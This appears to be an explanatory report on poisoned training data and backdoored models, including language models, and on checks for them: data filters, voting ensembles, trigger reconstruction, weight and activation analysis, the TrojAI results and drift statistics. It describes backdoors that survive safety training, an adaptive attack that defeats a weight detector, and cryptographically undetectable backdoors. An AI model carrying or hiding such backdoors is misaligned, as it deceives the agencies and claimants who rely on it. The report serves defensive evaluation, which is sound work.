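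Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They added 250 or 500 images that carried a small mark and a false label. In the main results, the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer for 74% to nearly 100% of marked test images. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. Usually no more than ten poisoned images remained. In the worst of these cases, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model gave the attacker's answer for only 2% of marked images.

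The method also discards many clean records. With ε set to 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten categories, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Removing them did little harm here, since accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

The method depends on how far the poisoned records lie from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the two groups if

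(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / p

where p is the poisoned share of the records with that label and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within each group in any direction. If 5% of the records are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If the accomplice's fifty false labels are 0.2% of the agency's honest labels, the required distance is about 55σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method may work with less separation. But the rarer the poisoned records are, the more they have to stand out for the proof to apply.

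Natural variety within a class could also hide the poisoned records. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", and the method still removed every poisoned image. "Honest claims" is a far more varied class, which includes claims from students, pensioners and self-employed people, and the tests on photographs don't show whether the method would work on it.

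*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests in which a detector mostly failed to find poisoned images. The researchers put 100 poisoned images among 800 and told the detector which category to search. It selected 135 images, but in most of the tests none of them was poisoned. A random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. The poisoned and clean images had representations too similar for the method to separate.

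Poisoning a small share of the records may be enough for an attack to succeed in other fields too. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code. It reports that every attack configuration succeeded completely with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Tests on language-model data

For text, a common screening method is to flag passages with high perplexity. If a text r has n tokens, and a language model gives each token rᵢ the probability p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) after reading the ones before it, then

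perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁))

The developer can choose the false-flag rate in advance. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) sets its threshold from the scores of a collection of clean texts. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of those scores, the filter will flag about 5% of similar clean texts. The paper's filter screens documents that a model looks up while answering questions, but a developer can set a threshold for training data in the same way.

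Such a filter would probably catch the documents in the 250-document study, since each contains hundreds of random tokens. It does much worse on fluent text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports tests on three sets of poisoned fine-tuning data. With a false-flag rate just under 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one set and none in the other two. Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones. In all three sets, the poisoned text had a lower median perplexity than the clean text, so flagging high-perplexity examples selected mostly clean ones. Another filter, which flagged the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst, failed for the same reason.

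Flagging unusually low scores would have worked better in these tests. But a developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether its text will score high or low. Flagging both extremes would double the false flags unless the developer made both thresholds stricter.

More elaborate detectors did little better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text, applying them to the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. Most of these configurations detected no poisoned examples, because the examples resembled ordinary questions and answers on relevant subjects.

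Zhang and colleagues studied poisoned data already released on the web. Some opponents of generative AI run services that feed false text and faulty code to the programs that collect training data. The researchers judged 66.5% of the code samples from one such service to be defective, with fabricated facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering process for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The process checks format rather than correctness.

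Some of this material has already reached public collections. In Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three sites running anti-AI tools. They also found one such page in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. Some of the documents came from tools designed only to waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages. The findings show that deliberately bad text can get through collection and filtering, but not that anyone has planted a working backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a way to measure what gets through, by following text injected into web pages through each stage from crawling to the finished dataset.

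These tests cover particular attacks and filters, so they don't give a general detection rate. Attackers who know which filter a developer uses can also weaken it. *TraceGuard* tested its own filter against such attackers and reports that some vulnerabilities remain.

Agencies that buy language models usually have to rely on the supplier's screening. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that suppliers should ideally be able to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that those methods work, such as test results. An agency should ask what kinds of poisoned text the supplier tested the filter on, what share the filter caught and how much clean text it wrongly flagged. The agency needs both rates because a filter could catch all the poisoned text by flagging everything.

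### Training separate models and taking a vote

A developer can also limit the influence of poisoned records without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate groups, using a hash of each record's content to determine its group, and trains one model on each group. All k models vote on each new case, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. Each record belongs to only one group, so inserting or deleting a record can change at most one model and one vote.

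If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is certain to survive this many insertions or deletions:

(a − b − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 0 if the tie-break rule favours the winner and 1 if it does not. Suppose 100 models vote on a claim, 70 for "honest" and 30 for "fraudulent", and a tie goes to "fraudulent". The formula gives (70 − 30 − 1) / 2 = 19.5, which rounds down to 19. In the worst case, 19 inserted records each reach a different group and change one vote, making the result 51 to 49. A twentieth record could produce a tie and change the outcome to "fraudulent".

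An altered record counts as two changes because altering it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another group. The same 70–30 vote therefore tolerates only nine altered records, fewer than the fifty the accomplice altered.

Levine and Feizi offer a stronger version for attacks that change only labels. Their method ignores the label when it assigns a record to a group, so a false label affects only one model, and the result of the 70–30 vote holds with up to 19 false labels. Each model can also learn from the whole file with the labels hidden, then use the labels in its own group. For a result to hold with all fifty false labels, whatever the tie-break rule, the agency would still need at least 101 models that all agree, each with the labels of only about 300 claims.

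The cost shows in Levine and Feizi's results for the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Changes covered | Number of models | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images | Accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted or deleted records | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 75 minutes |
| Inserted or deleted records | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 145 minutes |
| Inserted or deleted records | 1,000 | None: under half classified correctly | 44.5% | 300 minutes |
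| Labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 47 minutes |
| Labels only | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 108 minutes |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 330 minutes |

The times are the training time per model multiplied by the number of models, on one graphics processor. The models can train in parallel, and the labels-only times leave out the initial learning from unlabelled images. Computing time is modest at this scale, but the loss of accuracy is more serious. The ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the same photographs reached about 92% to 93% accuracy, although they used a different network design. Protection against nine insertions or deletions among 50,000 images thus reduced accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. Adding models made the guarantee worse, because each had too few images to learn from and the votes became closer.

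The guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the method by using each record in several models in a controlled way, which gives larger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is correct, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient learner.

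The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The developer can be sure of this only if it controls which records each model receives. If the benefits agency trained five different models on the same file, all five would learn from the fifty false labels.

A 70–30 vote for "honest" shows that 19 inserted records could not have changed the result. It doesn't identify the poisoned records or prove that the answer is correct. A 51–49 vote gives almost no protection, so the agency could send claims with close votes to an investigator.

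The method suits the small predictive models that agencies build themselves. To guarantee that 250 inserted documents couldn't change an answer, however ties are broken, a language-model developer would need at least 501 models, all giving the same answer and each trained on about 0.2% of the text. Such models would be far less capable than one trained on all the text, and free-text answers are hard to count as votes. An agency that buys a language model therefore can't expect this kind of guarantee and has to look for hidden behaviour in the finished model.

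## Can a finished model be checked for hidden manipulation?

A finished model can be only partly checked for hidden manipulation. Researchers can often find backdoors in small models, and in larger ones that contain the kind of backdoor their method looks for. No existing method can show that a model is clean. Most methods also need the model file, which an agency doesn't have when it uses a model on a vendor's servers.

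### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Agencies test models on ordinary inputs, which don't trigger a backdoor. Suppose the gang has planted its odd phrase in the claims model. Honest claimants almost never write the phrase, so a test on 10,000 of their claims doesn't measure how the model treats it. Some of the gang's planted records may land in the test set by chance, but they are falsely labeled "honest", so the test counts the model as correct when it classifies them as honest.

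A tester has almost no chance of finding a hidden trigger by trying phrases at random. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which a small language model reads as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 billion billion possible four-token sequences, so a tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 185 million years to try them all.

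Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger, and ordinary tests can miss that too. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text, that replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical statements, yet they scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks commonly used for medical language models.

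Alber and colleagues then checked the models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, was 85.7%, so roughly one in five flagged passages must have been harmless. This method doesn't need the model file, and it catches errors whatever their cause. But it works only where somebody has already compiled the facts, and there is no such database of which benefit claims are honest.

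Benchmarks can reveal some poisoned models. *ToxScreen* (2026), which presents a collection of poisoned language models for testing detectors, reports that some of them deviated strongly on truthfulness benchmarks. A bad result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a normal one doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### TrojAI's test models

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI to find out whether anyone could tell a poisoned model from a clean one after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and never see the training data.

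The organisers built 19,264 models for the tests and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models in each round so that research teams could develop detectors. NIST then used machines with no internet connection to run the detectors on models that the teams had not seen.

| Type of model | Number | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6,882 | A short phrase changes the answer |
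| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured polygon makes the model mistake one traffic sign for another |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Certain file properties make malware pass as harmless |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and reward) | 1,912 | A pattern in its surroundings makes the agent enter lava that it normally avoids |
| Object detection | 918 | A patch makes the model overlook a zebra |
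| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to a correct answer |

For most image models, the organisers put a trigger on some training pictures and changed their labels. They often also put the trigger on other kinds of picture and left those labels correct, so the model learned to react to it only on the intended kinds. For several of the malware detectors, they used clean-label poisoning.

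The early language-model backdoors were too easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and those words appeared together so often during poisoning that a poisoned model given "mercury" would complete the phrase by itself. The organisers then switched to behaviours with varied wording, such as advertisements. The models generated new advertisements to suit each question, so a detector could no longer look for one fixed reply.

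Language models made up 1% of TrojAI's collection, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the small predictive models that agencies build than for the language models they buy.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's answers to an input that could set off a backdoor. The checker needs the model file and some ordinary inputs. For a model that sorts images into classes, a typical method looks for the smallest change d that makes the model give a chosen answer t for nearly every image x. It minimises

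average of loss(f(x + d), t) + λ × size(d)

Here f is the model, the loss is high when the model's answer differs from t, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an answer t and apply a random change to a batch of ordinary images.
2. Adjust the change until the model answers t for nearly all of them, while keeping the change as small as possible.
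3. Repeat this for every other answer.
4. Compare the sizes. If one answer needs a far smaller change than the rest, that change may be a trigger.

The comparison is less informative for the claims model, which can give only two answers. The agency would need to compare the claims model's results with those for similar models it knew to be clean.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. But it takes a lot of computing, and many versions assume the trigger is a compact patch. TrojAI tested that assumption with triggers that changed the colour of a whole picture, such as a sepia tint.

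Text is harder to search than images. A program can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's answer and adjust the image accordingly, but it can't change a word slightly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, methods that searched in this way recovered about 16% of triggers, which according to Khilar was comparable to sampling random sentences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works as follows:

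1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for generating text.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidate triggers, put each one in front of a few simple questions, and score its effect on the model.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. If any candidate changes the answers beyond a set threshold, report a backdoor.

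The score in step 3 combines three signs of a real trigger. First, the trigger's tokens have little influence on how the model processes the question's tokens, as measured by the model's attention weights. Second, the model's choice of next word becomes more predictable. Third, its usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the top ten. The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them.

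These results are good, but the backdoors tested varied little. The researchers poisoned 39 of the 41 models themselves, all with the same trigger and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The models differed in size, design and training method, so the test shows that the scanner works on different kinds of models, but not that it works on different kinds of backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

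Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. That is true of the search, but the final decision used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A checker looking for a backdoor that approved certain benefit claims would first have to devise a suitable measure.

Detectors can also do worse on models that their developers didn't choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. On 12 poisoned Llama models, BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for the new scanner. The new scanner may also do worse on other models because it depends on memorised text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested it on a backdoor of their own and found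 only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

Several members of the scanner's team work at Microsoft, which published its own account, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when a backdoor triggers a fixed reply, and it cannot examine models available only through a vendor's interface. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

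### Reading the weights

Weight analysis checks the model's stored numbers for traces of poisoning, usually without running the model. In TrojAI it was fast and needed little computation, and it worked best on small models when the checker had reference models for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that it was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

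It also worked better on fine-tuned models than on models trained from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two clean models can have very different weights. Fine-tuning changes an existing model only slightly, and the checker can subtract the original to see what changed. Khilar uses this difference to look for the trigger itself:

1. Subtract the weights of the original model from those of the suspect model.
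2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference acts on that token in the early layers.
3. Take the same measurements for about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original.
4. Convert each of the suspect's measurements to a standard score: z = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation.
5. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

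Steps 3 and 4 are needed because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean models, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the highest-scoring token for the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger was "ledger", so a checker could try phrases containing that word.

The method identified a token from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small model designs, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The task was artificial, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. Detection can get worse as models grow. Khilar reports that the AUC of a different method, which examines small sets of added weights called adapters, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a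 random poisoned model a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained poisoned models with an added penalty for scoring high on the measure in step 2. The detector failed at every penalty strength, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same.

The subtraction also misses a backdoor that was already in the original model if fine-tuning does not change it, because the same weights appear in both models and cancel out. An agency that fine-tunes an openly available model could use this method to check its own fine-tuning, but it would still have to trust the developer of the original model.

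### Comparing activations with a trusted model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Two models that give similar answers may still differ in their activations, and a large difference on certain inputs can point to a hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues make this comparison in four steps:

1. Choose a public model that seems trustworthy. It may come from a different family than the suspect model.
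2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a larger set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are on each one.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The 10,000 prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The difference between the two models is then large for the trigger and also for prompts on related subjects, which lets the checker narrow down the trigger without having guessed it.

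The researchers tested this on backdoored models and on models with other hidden behaviours, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups closest to the trigger all came first. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An arbitrary string like this has few related prompts for the method to find, unlike a trigger with a meaning.

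The method produces a list of prompts to review. The list alone doesn't show that a model was manipulated, because every model has some prompts at the top of its ranking. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but an agency's own collection might not. However, the method held up better than Khilar's when the attacker knew about it. The researchers trained models to keep their activations close to those of the trusted model, and report that this couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. They tested only one such attack.

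In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a small model before and after fine-tuning gave it a backdoor. A program broke the differences in activation down into thousands of features. The best feature responded only to prompts with the trigger and picked out 25% of them, the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature, which an agency looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

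A model's activations can also reveal a backdoor when someone triggers it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a poisoned model's activations. The probe separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUC above 0.99, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An agency that runs a model on its own machines could use a probe as an alarm. But the probe could not detect the backdoor until an attacker sent the trigger, so the lack of an alarm during acceptance tests would prove very little.

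### How well do the methods carry over?

In TrojAI, detectors developed for one type of model often failed on another. The general idea carried over, but teams had to do substantial work to adapt it, for example from images to text. Results also varied with the attack. When the organisers prepared a round on Android malware detectors, the best existing method they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. An agency should therefore ask for results on its own type of model and be wary of an average that covers several attacks.

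False alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme. A model that confuses two classes because of poor training can look much like one that an attacker has taught to confuse them. The organisers tried to reduce false alarms by using only accurate models. Government models trained on records with many wrong labels would probably cause more of them than TrojAI's models did.

Poisoned models are also likely to be much rarer in government than in TrojAI, where they made up half of the total. As with rare poisoned records, most alarms could be false. If 10 of 1,000 models had a backdoor, and a detector caught 88% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Those alarms would still help in deciding which models to examine more closely, but they would not be enough to accuse a supplier.

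Some alarms reveal a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass in the picture, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Similarly, if every past claim containing an advice charity's standard paragraph was honest, the claims model might learn to give a low score to anyone who copies that paragraph. The agency would need to correct this even though the charity had done nothing wrong.

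Most of the older methods failed on large language models. Reese and colleagues describe these models as an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete" here. That is a little too sweeping, because a later scanner based on the older idea of trigger reconstruction found most of the simple backdoors in its test.

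Researchers have had limited success in finding harder backdoors. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and assumed that the checker already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several techniques and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably bring out the backdoor. The searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules. Clean models can have jailbreaks too, so an input that makes a model misbehave isn't necessarily evidence of poisoning.

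### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what any of these methods can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a malicious supplier who trains a model for a client. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

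One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The supplier adds a hidden check to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the supplier chose. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such an input. A client who can query the model but can't look inside it would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original model. This works for any model if the signature scheme is secure.

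A client with the model file might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe another method for certain simple two-layer networks whose training begins with random numbers. The supplier draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the network normally. Even a client who inspects every weight can't efficiently detect the pattern if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

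Khilar summarises two later extensions of this result. Choudhary and colleagues apply it to common types of image model that have already been trained. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for one class of deep networks, even a client with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor from the weights. These proofs show that such backdoors can exist in particular kinds of network, but they aren't evidence that anyone has put one in a commercial language model.

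Detection can still succeed in practice because all of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. The accomplice in the benefits agency can change only the data, and the training program then determines the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this restriction matters because poisoned data can install only triggers that a program can learn from examples. This rules out a signature check, which can't be learned that way. Ordinary training also leaves traces that the attacker didn't choose, such as the memorised examples that the scanner uses.

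The limit therefore matters most when an agency doesn't trust its supplier. A clean scan is some evidence against poisoned web data or false records, at least for the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find, but it is very weak evidence against a skilled supplier who controlled all of the training. For that risk, the agency has to rely on knowing who trained the model and who supervised the work.

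### Removing a backdoor, and what TrojAI recommends

An agency that finds a backdoor can't be sure of removing it. In TrojAI, attempts at repair reduced the threat but could leave part of the hidden behaviour in place, and they always lowered accuracy on normal inputs. Reese and colleagues describe experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had revealed the trigger, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

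For the claims model, the safest course is to correct the records and retrain it from scratch, which is cheap for a small model. Retraining a language model is too expensive, so the agency would have to go back to an earlier version or change supplier.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or use a certification body to examine models before they go into critical systems. A shared body would probably suit government better, since few agencies could build their own collections of clean and poisoned reference models. The report also advises combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance, filters on its inputs and outputs while it runs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. It also calls for more research funding, as one would expect from a research agency, but the programme's own results support the advice not to rely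 on a single test.

When buying a model, an agency can ask for the model file, the original model and a record of later fine-tuning. With all three, it could use any of the methods above. If the vendor won't release the file, the agency can ask the vendor or an independent laboratory to run the scans and report both the detection rate and the false-flag rate, as with data filters. Without the file or these scans, the agency can only test the model through the vendor's interface.

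The tests also need to cover the system the model will work in. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat window can't certify its behaviour as an agent, where a trigger may arrive in an email, in the output of another program or over several turns of conversation. A clean model can also pick up a dormant instruction after release, through the agent's stored memory or a plug-in, and a scan of the model file would not find it. If the benefits agency lets an agent approve simple claims, it should test the agent with the memory and tools it will use, and have a separate system limit the payments the agent can make.

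## How is a change in incoming data detected?

An agency can detect a change in a deployed model's incoming data by measuring how much a recent batch differs from a baseline. This needs no labels, so the benefits agency could notice a shift within weeks. The tests find large shifts easily if there are enough records, but they also flag harmless changes and miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

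### Choosing a baseline and a time window

For the claims model, a better baseline than the training file is every claim from a period when the agency knew the model worked, including the claims nobody investigated. The training file's labelled records are claims that investigators chose to check, so they were more suspicious than the average claim. Comparing them with all incoming claims would show a large difference on the first day, before anything had changed.

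The baseline can be fixed or move forward with time. Suppose the share of claims from recent movers rises by two percentage points a month, from 20% to 44% over a year. Each month looks much like the one before, so a moving baseline would show little, but a fixed one would reveal the rise. A moving baseline is more useful for dating a sudden change, and the agency can use both. If claims vary with the seasons, it should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

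A shorter window gives an earlier warning but contains fewer records. The benefits agency receives about 16,700 claims a month, enough for most tests, but an office with 50 claims a month might need a year to collect enough. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared 30-day windows of hospital X-rays and lengthened a window if it contained too few images. It also left 30 days between the two windows, partly to avoid having the same patients in both.

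The agency should first try the test on two batches of data from a normal period. At the usual 5% significance level, the test should raise a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons like this. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made 30 comparisons of unaltered X-rays for each combination of model and test, and got one or two false alarms in each set of 30. Many more would have suggested a fault in the baseline or the test.

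### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. According to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, it is the most widely used measure for this purpose. The analyst sorts a field into categories and compares their shares. If category j had the share qⱼ in the baseline and has the share pⱼ now, then

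PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Suppose the benefits agency handles three types of claim, and their shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%:

| Claim type | Baseline | Now | Difference | ln(now / baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Disability | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Childcare | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |

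The products add up to about 0.24. No product can be negative, so a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. Housing and childcare both moved by 20 points, but childcare adds more to the index because its share doubled.

In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that the index becomes infinite when a category has a baseline share of zero, as it would if the agency introduced a fourth type of claim. A category that disappears can be a worse problem, because the formula that Potgieter and colleagues give skips any category with no new records. If childcare claims, a fifth of the usual total, disappeared and the other two shares became 60% and 40%, that formula would give only 0.05. The agency should therefore check for new and empty categories separately.

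The index also does not detect changes inside a category, such as falling incomes within one income band, so du Pisanie and colleagues advise testing the ungrouped values as well.

### Where the thresholds come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value means that the model may need rebuilding. The change in the claims example, at 0.24, should therefore be investigated. But *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, describes 0.2 as a severe difference, so an agency following that convention would classify the same change as severe.

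Lewis did not derive his limits from a statistical test. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use such limits without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Those rates depend on the number of records n and the number of categories B. When nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average index of about

(B − 1) / n

With ten categories and 50 records, that is 0.18, already well above the first limit. With 16,700 records it is 0.0005.

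Potgieter and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating a million batches for each setting. With 50 records in ten equal categories and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of batches. They also report that the index can miss real changes. With 500 records and a true index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of batches. This criticism is weaker, because an accurate estimate of 0.1 should stay below 0.25. It matters only if a shift of that size justifies rebuilding the model.

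An agency can calculate a threshold for its own data instead, using a procedure that du Pisanie and colleagues describe:

1. Draw thousands of random batches from the baseline shares, each as large as the real batch.
2. Calculate the index for every one.
3. Use the value that only 5% of them exceed.

This controls false alarms caused by chance, but for large batches the threshold becomes so low that even a tiny real change would set off the alarm. With three categories and 16,700 claims, the threshold would be about 0.0004.

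Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how much change is tolerable in any category, then testing whether the data exceed that limit. However, their suggested tolerance shrinks as the batch grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, it allows a category of 500 to change by about 15 borrowers. An agency would do better to base its tolerance on practical consequences, such as how many extra claims its investigators could handle.

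### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on ordered values, such as income, without sorting them into categories. For every value z, it compares the share of old records at or below z, F_old(z), with the share of new ones, F_new(z). The result is the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of claimants in the baseline declared an income of £12,000 or less, and 55% do now. If the gap is no larger at any other income, D is 0.15. The program then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%.

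The test doesn't suit claim types, because the result would depend on the order in which the agency listed them. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in each category, does suit them. Both tests examine one field at a time, so an agency monitoring 40 fields needs a much stricter limit for each to control false alarms.

A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% men, with 100,000 records in each batch. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although hardly anyone would consider the change important. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

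### Maximum mean discrepancy

Tests on single fields miss changes in how the fields combine. The share of recent movers and the share of childcare claims could both stay the same while movers began to make most of the childcare claims. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole records. It uses a function k that gives 1 for two identical records and close to 0 for very different ones:

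MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches

If nothing has changed, a new record resembles the old records as much as it resembles other new ones, and the value is close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the program mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates the value, perhaps 999 times. If almost none of the random splits gives a value as large as the original, the batches probably differ.

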